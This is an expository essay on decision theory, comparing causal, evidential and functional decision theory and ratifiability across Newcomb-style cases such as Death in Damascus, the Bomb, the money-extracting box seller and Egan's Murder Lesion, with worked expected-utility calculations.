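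Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, describes a case in which Death is right 60% of the time about people who decide on a city, but always right about people who remain undecided. A man who decides on either city has a 40% chance of survival, and one who remains undecided has none. It seems that he should decide on a city, though he will then think that the other city would have given him a 60% chance. Schwarz considers several responses, including that every choice is irrational, that decision theory gives no answer, and that it needs a backup rule, but does not settle on one.

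Gallow replied in a comment on the post that a balance point still exists if indecision is treated as a third option, worth 0 wherever Death is. The agent should give indecision a probability of zero and each city a probability of one-half. But an agent with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision should not be a separate option, but insists that any theory recommending it must take its drawbacks into account.

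Arif Ahmed used a related case, "Dicing with Death" (2014), as a counterexample to causal decision theory. For a small fee d, a merchant offers to let the man use a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation. If x is the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, the causal expected utilities are

- going to Aleppo: 10(1 − x)
- staying in Damascus: 10x
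- buying the coin toss: 5 − d.

Whatever x is, at least one of going and staying is worth 5 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends paying for the toss. Yet if Death always foresees the man's own choices, the man is certain to die without the toss and has an even chance of surviving with it. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

A blog post with the same title, *Dicing with death*, argues that the result depends on what else Death can foresee. It compares an evidential reasoner with a causal reasoner that stays evenly divided between the cities. Their average payoffs are:

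| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's example is the third row. The post counts the first two against evidential decision theory, but an evidential reasoner that could choose to stay undecided would also get 5 there. In the third row, causal decision theory does not clearly recommend indecision, since the man would prefer any of his three acts to remaining undecided. The toss is not ratifiable either. If the man were certain he would buy it, he would think Death equally likely to be in each city, and he could save the fee by going straight to one of them.

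The post tests the intuition behind Ahmed's verdict by supposing that the man must lose both arms to use the coin. Tossing it then seems less obviously right, because he could instead go straight to a city, believing he has an even chance of survival. Lu objects that Ahmed needs to explain how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, and doubts that the intuition for paying would survive a full explanation. The third row is still a real difficulty for causal decision theory, because a man who refuses the toss and picks a city is sure to die and can work this out in advance.

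### Schwarz's boxes

The earlier example with a black box and a white box has no ratifiable pure act if the agent must open one of them. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor predicted black | Predictor predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent opens black** | $2 | $1,000 |
| **Agent opens white** | $1,000,000 | $1 |

With an accurate predictor, the correct-prediction rule and evidential decision theory both recommend the black box, since a correctly predicted choice of black yields $2 and a correctly predicted choice of white yields $1. Schwarz finds this as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent about to open the black box knows that the white one almost certainly contains $1,000,000, and that its choice cannot affect the contents. But an agent that decides on white also expects more in the other box, with $1 in white and $1,000 in black. Schwarz concludes that the agent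 should remain undecided.

To compare the possible mixtures, suppose that the predictor foresees the agent's odds and makes its own prediction with the same odds, but by an independent draw. Let b be the probability of black. The expected payoffs of opening each box are

- black: 2b + 1,000(1 − b) = 1,000 − 998b
- white: 1,000,000b + (1 − b) = 1 + 999,999b.

The two boxes have equal expected payoffs when 999 = 1,000,997b, so b is about 0.001. The only ratifiable mixture therefore opens the black box about 0.1% of the time and earns about $999 on average. Nearly all of this average comes from the roughly one in a thousand cases where the agent opens white and the predictor drew black. About 99.8% of the time, both draws are white and the agent gets $1.

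An even mixture earns far more. Each of the four cells has a probability of one-quarter, so the average payoff is about $250,251. But the mixture isn't ratifiable, because an agent that expects to mix evenly values the white box at about $500,000 and the black box at $501. The agent would rather open the white box for certain, and would get $1 if the predictor foresaw that change of mind.

The gap between $999 and $250,251 arises because changing the odds changes both how often the agent opens each box and how often the predictor predicts each one. Ratifiability takes account only of the first effect, since the agent cannot affect a prediction already made. But if the predictor copies the odds, agents that open black 1% of the time average about $9,911, almost ten times as much as those that keep to the ratifiable 0.1%. The extra money comes mainly from more frequent predictions of black,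 which put the million in the white box.

The ratifiable mixture can also be the one that earns the most, as in the Mean Demon. Both kinds of misjudgment pay the same there, so changing the odds has the same effect through the agent's act as through the prediction, and both effects are zero at two-thirds. In Schwarz's boxes, one kind of misjudgment pays $1,000 and the other pays $1,000,000, so the two effects are zero at very different odds.

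The correct-prediction rule earns just $2 because it considers only pure acts. If it also compared mixed acts by their average payoffs when the predictor has correctly foreseen the odds, it would choose almost exactly the even mixture. The case for mixing depends on the predictor's draw being independent of the agent's. If the predictor foresaw which box the agent would open, the even mixture would average $1.50, the ratifiable mixture would average about $1, and opening the black box would earn the most, at $2.

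## Predictors that make mistakes

Most of the comparisons so far between the correct-prediction rule and ratifiability have assumed a predictor that never errs. Real predictors do err, and their accuracy matters to some rules for choosing and not to others. In the examples that follow, q stands for the predictor's accuracy and is the same for every act unless an example gives separate figures. (Earlier examples used the letter for the agent's own probability of doing an act.)

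### Accuracy thresholds

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential expected utilities in dollars are

- one box: 1,000,000q
- two boxes: 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

One-boxing has the higher average payoff once q exceeds 0.5005, so an evidential reasoner takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor is more accurate for one act than for the other, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. For example, if the predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers but only 2% of one-boxers, one-boxers still average $20,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

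In this problem, the other two rules' recommendations don't depend on q. Taking both boxes is always the only ratifiable act, and the correct-prediction rule always selects one box. If the predictor is always wrong, an agent that follows the correct-prediction rule still takes one box and gets nothing, when taking both would have given it $1,001,000.

In other problems, predictor error changes which acts are ratifiable. Suppose there are two acts, a and b, and each is the best response to the prediction that the agent will do it. Act a beats b by G if the predictor predicted a, and b beats a by L if it predicted b. An agent that learns it will do a assigns probability q to the predictor having predicted a, and 1 − q to it having predicted b. Act a is therefore ratifiable if qG ≥ (1 − q)L, or equivalently q ≥ L/(G + L).

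Skyrms's nice demon pays 1 for a match on act 1 and 2 for a match on act 2. For act 1, G is 1 and L is 2, so act 1 is ratifiable only if q is at least 2/3. For act 2, G is 2 and L is 1, so q need only be at least 1/3. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, only act 2 is ratifiable, so the prediction of act 1, the worse of the two, is no longer self-fulfilling. An agent certain that the demon had predicted act 1 would still do act 1, but expecting to do act 1 no longer gives the agent enough reason to believe the demon predicted it.

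The demon's mistakes can leave the agent better off. With a perfect demon, a causal reasoner that starts out 90% sure of act 1 settles on it and gets 1. If the demon is only 60% accurate, the same agent thinks there is a 58% chance that the demon predicted act 1. Act 1 is then worth 0.58 and act 2 is worth 0.84, so the agent does act 2 and gets 1.2 on average.

Below 1/3, neither act is ratifiable, because each act is strong evidence that the demon has put the reward on the other. In the Mean Demon case, by contrast, error could make an act ratifiable.

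### What the correct-prediction rule can lose

A simple example shows how the correct-prediction rule can fail:

| | Predictor predicted a | Predictor predicted b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does a** | 100 | −1,000 |
| **Agent does b** | 50 | 50 |

The rule selects a, since 100 is more than 50. But at 90% accuracy, a averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, while b always pays 50. Act a is not ratifiable either, because an agent that learned it would do a would prefer b. The predictor must be right about 95.5% of the time before a is the better choice on either test.

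The possible loss has a limit. Let e be the highest error rate for any act, and let M be the most that a wrong prediction can change any act's payoff. Suppose the correct-prediction rule selects a, while b has the highest evidential expected utility.

1. The predictor is wrong about an act with a probability of at most e, and an error changes the payoff by at most M. The evidential expected utility of each act is therefore within eM of its payoff when correctly predicted.
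2. It follows that V(a) is at least u(a, a) − eM, and V(b) is at most u(b, b) + eM.
3. The rule selected a, so u(a, a) is at least as high as u(b, b). The loss, V(b) − V(a), is therefore at most 2eM.

In the example, e is 0.1 and M is 1,100, so the bound is 220. The actual loss is 60. Subtracting the gap between the two correctly predicted payoffs, here 50, gives a tighter bound of 170. In Newcomb's problem that gap is $999,000 and M is $1,000,000, so the rule loses nothing as long as e is at most 0.4995, or equivalently, the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.5005.

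The error rate must hold separately for each act, because a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still have a 100% error rate for one of them. High accuracy is also not enough if the stakes are large. If the agent loses 1,000,000 with each error, a predictor that errs once in a thousand cases still leaves the agent with an average loss of 1,000 per case.

The bound will not reassure a causal theorist, because it measures the loss in evidential expected utility. With a perfect predictor the bound is zero, but a causal theorist thinks that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gives up $1,000.

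### Where the errors come from

Two predictors can be equally accurate but make mistakes for different reasons. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. It might know how the agent has acted before, or that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. MacAskill adds that any predictor better than chance can create a Newcomb problem. With the standard payoffs, the predictor's accuracy must exceed 0.5005, but a smaller sum in the transparent box would lower this threshold.

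Suppose that 75% of Scots take one box, 75% of English people take two, and equal numbers of each face a predictor that uses only nationality. Its accuracy is 75% for both acts. For someone who knows only this figure, the evidential expected value is $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for two. But a Scot who knows the predictor's method is certain that it predicted one box, whatever she does. One box will pay her $1,000,000 and two boxes $1,001,000, so even an evidential reasoner takes both. The 75% figure is an average over the population, and it no longer applies to someone who knows which trait the predictor used.

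A predictor could also simulate the agent only some of the time. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer model a 75% accurate predictor this way. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. It is always right when it simulates the agent and right half the time when it doesn't, which makes it 75% accurate overall.

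An agent looking at the boxes may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to find an extra $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. There are two main views about how likely it is to be the simulation:

- The coin still has an even chance of having landed tails, and on tails the agent is equally likely to be either copy. The probability is 1/4.
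- The agent should count the copies it expects to exist. There is always one real agent, and on average half a simulation. The probability is 1/3.

On the first view, the causal expected utility of taking one box is higher than that of taking both by 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $249,250. On the second, the difference is about $332,667. A causal theorist can therefore take one box, provided a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money.

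The model extends to other accuracies. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability s, its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. A causal reasoner that counts copies gives itself a probability of s/(1 + s) of being the simulation, and prefers one box if s is above 0.001, which means an accuracy above 0.5005. Evidential reasoners switch to one box at the same accuracy. The two don't agree in this way about the predictor that goes by nationality, because it runs no simulation that the agent could be.

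The source of the prediction also matters in functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent following this theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different act everywhere that procedure runs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares this to predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, where the prediction and the calculator's output both depend on addition. An agent following the theory takes one box if the predictor simulates the agent, and two if the predictor bases its prediction on nationality.

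MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He also imagines turning a simple physical cause into a full predictor step by step, where at some step a tiny change would switch the advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied in comments on the post that expected utility theory always has such switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse the choice.

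Demski's reply is convincing about the jump itself, and the payoffs suggest where the jump should come. One box is better if choosing it would have changed the prediction in more than one case in a thousand. A perceptive acquaintance might predict by gut feeling, partly from the agent's accent and age and partly from signs of how the agent is making up its mind. Only the signs of how it is deciding count toward the one in a thousand, but a small influence is enough. An agent that can tell when it is in a simulation is an extreme case. It would do best to take one box in the simulation and two in reality, which would make an otherwise excellent predictor wrong about it every time. MacAskill's complaint about motivation is harder to answer, since many people who favor one box would do so without asking how the predictor works.

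### A seller who is right three times in four

An imperfect predictor can also make money from an agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both sides know that her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer has no way of choosing at random that the seller cannot foresee. After subtracting the price, the payoffs are:

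| | Seller predicted first box | Seller predicted second box | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy first box** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buy second box** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buy nothing** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box someone buys contains $3 only if the seller failed to predict that purchase, which happens 25% of the time. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential reasoner declines. Someone following the correct-prediction rule also declines, because buying nothing has the highest payoff among the outcomes where the seller predicts correctly.

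A causal reasoner decides using its current beliefs about the prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller predicted the first box, the second box and no purchase. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the causal reasoner buys it. Once it takes its own purchase into account, it concludes that the box is probably empty and values it as the seller does.

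With $3 in the boxes, the seller makes a profit if her accuracy is above two-thirds. A less accurate seller can still profit by putting in less money, as long as she predicts better than chance. At 55% accuracy, for example, she could put in $2.10. The causal buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday it evaluates that purchase like any other future event, and expects to lose $0.25 on average. It therefore pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing. An evidential reasoner that expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem lies in Tuesday's choice.

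A causal reasoner might avoid being exploited by being unpredictable, but people are bad at this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, buying a box at random earns $0.50 on average and is ratifiable. But ordinary causal decision theory never requires the toss, since a mixture is never better than the best act in it. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it then causes a loss of $1, so a causal reasoner chooses a box directly and the seller's scheme works again.

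Causal theorists who require ratifiability would not endorse buying either box, because a buyer who learned which box they were going to buy would prefer the other. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. On his view, an act must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than the evidential reasoner. If she can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box even then, but he would also understand someone who said that rationality gives no verdict. This answers the charge that causal theory recommends a losing purchase, but it leaves the buyer without clear advice when the seller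 can foresee how the indecision will end.

Another reply is that the buyer should be more cautious. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope with $40. The boxes hold $100 in total. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, all the money is in the other, and if it expected the envelope, each box holds $50. Whatever the agent believes, the expected values of the two boxes average $50, so a risk-neutral causal reasoner never takes the envelope.

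Solomon applies a rule that values an act by starting from its worst outcome and adding each improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor predicted the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box, then values either box at $31.25 and can take the $40. Solomon leaves open whether such caution is rational. If it isn't, he says, causal theorists can dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake about risk.

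The same caution protects the buyer less against Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. The buyer would value a $3 box with an even chance of being full at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and decline it. But a seller who is 80% accurate could put in $4.50. The cautious buyer would then value at least one box at $0.125 or more, buy it, and lose $0.10 on average. A seller who is accurate enough can offset any fixed risk discount of this sort by raising the prize.

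Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different kind of caution, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities. In one set the first box is probably empty, and in another the second box is. The buyer judges each purchase by the set least favorable to that purchase, and so buys neither box. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is better under every set of probabilities.

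Defenders could instead accept the losses. Most causal theorists already accept that their advice changes over time. In Newcomb's problem, they would pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines the agent, but afterward they take two. Evidential reasoners face a similar conflict if both boxes are transparent, since they would commit to one box beforehand but take both after seeing the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in each of these cases, the agent loses influence over the box or learns what it holds between the two times. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. A causal theorist could follow on Tuesday the plan they would have chosen on Monday. This would avoid paying the $0.20, but it doesn't help with the single offer.

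Weatherson gives a more general reason not to judge a theory by its average returns. In his game, a player sees the result of a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
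| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says Up after heads. After tails, an evidential reasoner expects 44 from Down, because the demon will work out that the coin landed tails, and only 34 from Up, because the demon would learn nothing from hearing Up and would guess at random. The evidential reasoner therefore says Down after tails and averages 42 over both results of the coin. Gallow's version of causal decision theory favors Up after tails as well, so someone who follows it leaves the demon guessing at random and averages 127. The difference comes from the payoff of 400, which has no bearing on the choice after tails. If that payoff were below 60, the evidential reasoner would do better on average.

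Weatherson's game shows that a higher average in one problem does not prove a theory right. The seller's offer is still a bigger problem for orthodox causal theory than a low average would be, because the buyer could have kept its money by doing nothing. The evidential player in Weatherson's game still gains, but less.

### Bomb

Unlike the buyer, who never learns what the seller predicted, the agent in MacAskill's Bomb knows the prediction before choosing. It must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict its choice, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the only person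 left in the universe and will never face another predictor.

| | Predictor predicted Left | Predictor predicted Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes Left** | no cost | death |
| **Agent takes Right** | −$100 | −$100 |

If the agent had no note and could not see into the boxes, both acts would be ratifiable, since each is the best response to its own prediction. The correct-prediction rule and evidential decision theory would favor Left, which would cost nothing and carry a negligible risk of death. Once the agent sees the bomb, causal and evidential reasoners both take Right, and Right is the only ratifiable act. Functional decision theory still recommends Left, as does the correct-prediction rule if the agent applies it mechanically. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, was correct if the agent takes Right and wrong if the agent takes Left.

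MacAskill argues for Right from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. An agent that can see the bomb has this certainty, so the principle applies. Even if nobody should ever be completely certain of these things, a similar principle for near-certainty supports the same choice.

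Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same point with blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and they will never be in such a situation again. People known to refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this victim already has been, and Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. Weatherson also thinks that cases where the predictor is known to have erred provide some of the best arguments against theories that advise refusing.

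Demski defends Left by judging the policy, using the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. An agent whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb will almost certainly find no bomb and pay nothing, while one whose policy is to take Right will almost certainly pay $100. Demski compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor, and whose loss doesn't show that the bet was unwise. On this view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and Bomb's description makes the situation with the note almost impossible for an agent that would take Left.

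The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. Demski needs a reason to carry out a policy after learning that it has failed. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that the reason lies outside decision theory, in something like cooperation with one's past self. On this view, the practical advice is the same, but the act itself is not in the agent's present interest.

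MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that they prefer hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so the policy already uses the new information. Judging policies and judging acts lead to different choices only when the agent's response to some information affects more than the case in which the agent receives that information, as when a predictor has simulated that response.

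MacAskill would say that it may be best to be the kind of agent that takes Left, yet still wrong to take Left. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent should consider which problems its dispositions will lead it into, but he notes that the best design depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish agents for following functional decision theory. Demski thinks that separating the best disposition from the right act leaves a difficulty for the other theories, because agents that follow them would often choose to hand their later decisions to a different procedure.

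The dispute depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's description leaves out. Another commenter on the post points out that if the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake. Taking Right in that case costs $100 once in a trillion trillion times and saves the agent's life, so it is also the best policy. The two ways of judging conflict only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb.

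In that version, an agent that sees a bomb can't be sure that it is the real agent and not a simulation. The commenter notes that a selfish agent should still take Right, because a simulation that ends at the moment of choice has nothing to gain or lose. Suppose instead that the agent cares about the real agent, as the simulated agent in the 75% model had to. If it expects to take Right, it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Taking Left would then mean a 50% chance of burning to death and a 50% chance of saving the real agent $100, so Right is better. If it expects to take Left, the real agent hardly ever sees a bomb, so it is almost certainly the simulation and Left is better. Both acts are then ratifiable, so the possibility of being a simulation does not settle the choice.

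The case for the policy of taking Left also depends on the predictor's extremely low error rate. If the agent would pay $10 million to avoid death, that policy is better only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If the predictor errs once in a hundred cases, the policy has an expected cost of $100,000, compared with about $100 for taking Right, so someone who judges the policy and someone who judges the act will both favor taking Right.

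## Measuring how far an act falls short of ratifiability

In some problems no act is ratifiable, yet many people judge one act clearly worse than the other. A pass-or-fail test cannot capture that judgment, because both acts fail it. The philosopher Andy Egan devised two such problems, in which a fact about the agent replaces the predictor. Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* circulated in 2005 and was published in a journal in 2007.

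### The button and the gun

In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is fairly sure he is not one, and nearly certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing looks safe as long as he expects not to press, but once he decides to press, he has to conclude that it will probably kill him.

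In the Murder Lesion, the agent is aiming a gun at King Alfred, whose death would bring a golden age. If the agent shoots and misses, Alfred will have it tortured. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so that they would miss, but it also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they never miss. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses these payoffs:

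| | Agent has the lesion | Agent lacks the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shoots** | −10 | 10 |
| **Agent refrains** | 0 | 0 |

The agent knows that 30% of people like it have the lesion. Of every 100 such people, 21 have the lesion and shoot, and 7 lack it and shoot, so the probability of the lesion given shooting is 21/28, or 0.75. The probability of the lesion given refraining is 9/72, or 0.125.

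If the probability of the lesion is p, shooting has a causal expected utility of 10 − 20p. This gives:

| | Supposing the agent shoots | Supposing the agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of shooting** | −5 | 7.5 |
| **Value of refraining** | 0 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable, because an agent that learned it would perform either one would prefer the other. Before deliberating, the agent assigns a 30% probability to having the lesion and values shooting at 4, which is why Egan took causal decision theory to require shooting. Egan thought that only refraining was rational. Refraining also comes out better under evidential decision theory, where shooting has a value of −5 and refraining has a value of 0.

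Tossing a coin does not help here as it did in Death in Damascus. The lesion affects nerve, and tossing a coin may not require nerve, so the decision to toss may be no evidence about the lesion. Joyce points out that, in that case, an agent that learned it would toss a fair coin would still assign a 30% probability to having the lesion. It would then value the toss at 2 and shooting outright at 4.

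### Joyce's reply

According to Joyce, an agent's present beliefs determine how it should evaluate its acts, but they do not alone determine what it should do. The agent should act on an evaluation only if its beliefs include all the available evidence about what its acts would cause and allow it to be confident that it will do whatever it evaluates as best.

At the start, the agent meets neither condition. It prefers to shoot but thinks there is only a 28% chance that it will. A rational agent with that preference has reason to expect to shoot, which makes the lesion more likely and shooting less attractive. The original case for shooting depended on shooting being unlikely. A parallel argument applies to an agent that prefers to refrain because it expects to shoot.

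Deliberation reaches equilibrium only when the two acts are worth the same, which requires a 50% probability of the lesion. If q is the probability of shooting and the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay fixed, the overall probability of the lesion is 0.75q + 0.125(1 − q). This equals 0.5 when q is 0.6. Joyce holds that the agent may then do either act.

The balance point moves if the agent revises its beliefs in another way. Joyce calls the first method "free" updating, because the agent treats its growing inclination to shoot as new data that can override the statistics on who shoots. Under "constrained" updating, the agent continues to believe that 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot, and that these rates apply to it too. If the agent's probability of having the lesion rises to 50%, its probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

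Joyce prefers the constrained method and concludes that a rational agent ends up leaning toward refraining, which partly explains Egan's intuition. But this explanation depends on preferring the constrained method, and Joyce admits to having no principled argument against free updating, under which the agent leans toward shooting.

The agent will regret whichever act it does, and Joyce accepts this. A principle that forbids acts the agent knows it will regret would forbid every act here. A weaker principle forbids such an act only if the agent has an alternative it would not regret, and the agent with the gun has none.

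The main objection is that Joyce's theory permits too much. Suppose that in the Psychopath Button, pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. Suppose also that he would put his chance of being a psychopath at 95% if he pressed and 1% if he didn't. His deliberation then settles when he is about 10% likely to press. If he does press, Joyce cannot call this irrational, even though Paul's expected payoff is −85 once he learns that he has pressed.

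Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, objects that a theory of this kind specifies how confident an agent should be about what it will do, when the agent asked what to do. Joyce can answer this objection by holding that a decision just is a self-fulfilling belief about one's own act, but that is a substantial further commitment. Plommer, who rejects mixed decisions as a solution to many of these cases, tentatively defends Joyce's version. Schwarz also considers indecision as an answer for Paul.

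### The argument for pressing

Causal theorists could instead deny that Egan's intuition is reliable. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Ahmed, a critic of causal decision theory, is claiming that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing case against the theory, not endorsing pressing. Timothy Luke Williamson's *Causal Decision Theory Is Safe from Psychopaths* (2021) defends the theory against the button case.

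Ahmed's later *Push the Button* (2012) argues that nobody with transitive preferences can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and also side with Egan. (Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.) Gallow describes a similar problem that shows how the conflict arises. An agent must choose one of three boxes, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly, has filled them as follows:

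- If it predicted box 1, it put $50 in box 3.
- If it predicted box 2, it put $150 in box 1.
- If it predicted box 3, it put $100 in box 2.

The other boxes are empty in each case. The causal expected utilities are:

| | Supposing box 1 | Supposing box 2 | Supposing box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | $15 | $120 | $15 |
| **Box 2** | $10 | $10 | $80 |
| **Box 3** | $40 | $5 | $5 |

When the boxes are compared in pairs, box 1 is better than box 2 whichever of the two the agent supposes it will choose, and box 2 is better than box 3 in the same way. Both comparisons resemble Newcomb's problem. The comparison between boxes 1 and 3 resembles Egan's cases, because an agent that chose either box would wish it had chosen the other. The regret is $25 for box 1 and $10 for box 3, so someone who wants the smaller regret prefers box 3 to box 1, which makes the three preferences cyclic. To keep the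 first two preferences and remain transitive, the agent has to prefer box 1 to box 3 and so accept the larger regret.

### Barnett's graded ratifiability

David James Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* turns the comparison of regrets into a rule. The agent should prefer a to b if

U(a | a) − U(b | a) > U(b | b) − U(a | b).

The left side is how much better a looks than b on the supposition that the agent does a. The right side is how much better b looks than a on the supposition that the agent does b. If neither act is ratifiable, both sides are negative, and the rule favors the act that falls short of ratifiability by less.

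In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one, whichever act you suppose you will choose. The left side is $1,000 and the right side is −$1,000, so the rule recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. In the Psychopath Button case with the figures above, pressing falls short of ratifiability by 85 and refraining by 9, so Paul should refrain.

The result is less welcome with Joyce's figures for the Murder Lesion. Shooting falls short by 5 and refraining by 7.5, so the rule recommends shooting, which Egan considered irrational. If the golden age is still worth 10, the rule recommends refraining only when torture is worse than about −12.9. At −20, for example, shooting falls short by 12.5 and refraining by 6.25.

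This is because, with two acts, summing the two comparisons ranks the acts as causal expected utility would for an agent that thinks it equally likely to do either. Such an agent would give the lesion a probability of (0.75 + 0.125)/2, or about 44%. This is below 50%, so it would shoot. The rule therefore ignores what the agent actually expects to do and uses even odds instead. It matches Egan's verdict only if shooting has the lower causal expected utility at those odds.

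The verdict can also change during deliberation. If the agent reaches balance by constrained updating, its probability for the lesion becomes 0.875 given shooting and 0.25 given refraining. Shooting then falls short by 7.5 and refraining by 5, so the rule recommends refraining even though the payoffs are the same. Applying the rule to the Murder Lesion therefore requires first deciding which conditional probabilities to use.

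Barnett's rule compares acts two at a time. With the three boxes, an agent who follows it prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Barnett recognizes that the rule leads to cyclic preferences. For each box, the agent prefers some other box, so a theory of choice needs more than this rule.

The rule also has a difficult case with only two acts. Podgorski describes a predictor who put $10,000 in box A if it predicted A. If it predicted B, it put $1,000 in box B and deposited $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account.

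| | Predictor predicted A | Predictor predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes A** | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent takes B** | $0 | $1,001,000 |

With an accurate predictor, both acts are ratifiable. Barnett's rule requires A, because A beats B by $10,000 on the supposition that the agent takes A, while B beats A by only $1,000 on the supposition that it takes B. Evidential decision theory requires B, because B comes with the million. Podgorski thinks the case for requiring B rests on giving oneself good news about money that is already in the bank, and so would support one-boxing too. That seems right as a reply to the evidential reasoner, but it doesn't show that B is irrational. An agent that takes B can reasonably say that B was the best act given the prediction. Podgorski mentions a modification that permits both acts whenever both are ratifiable, and has the agent compare shortfalls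 only when neither is.

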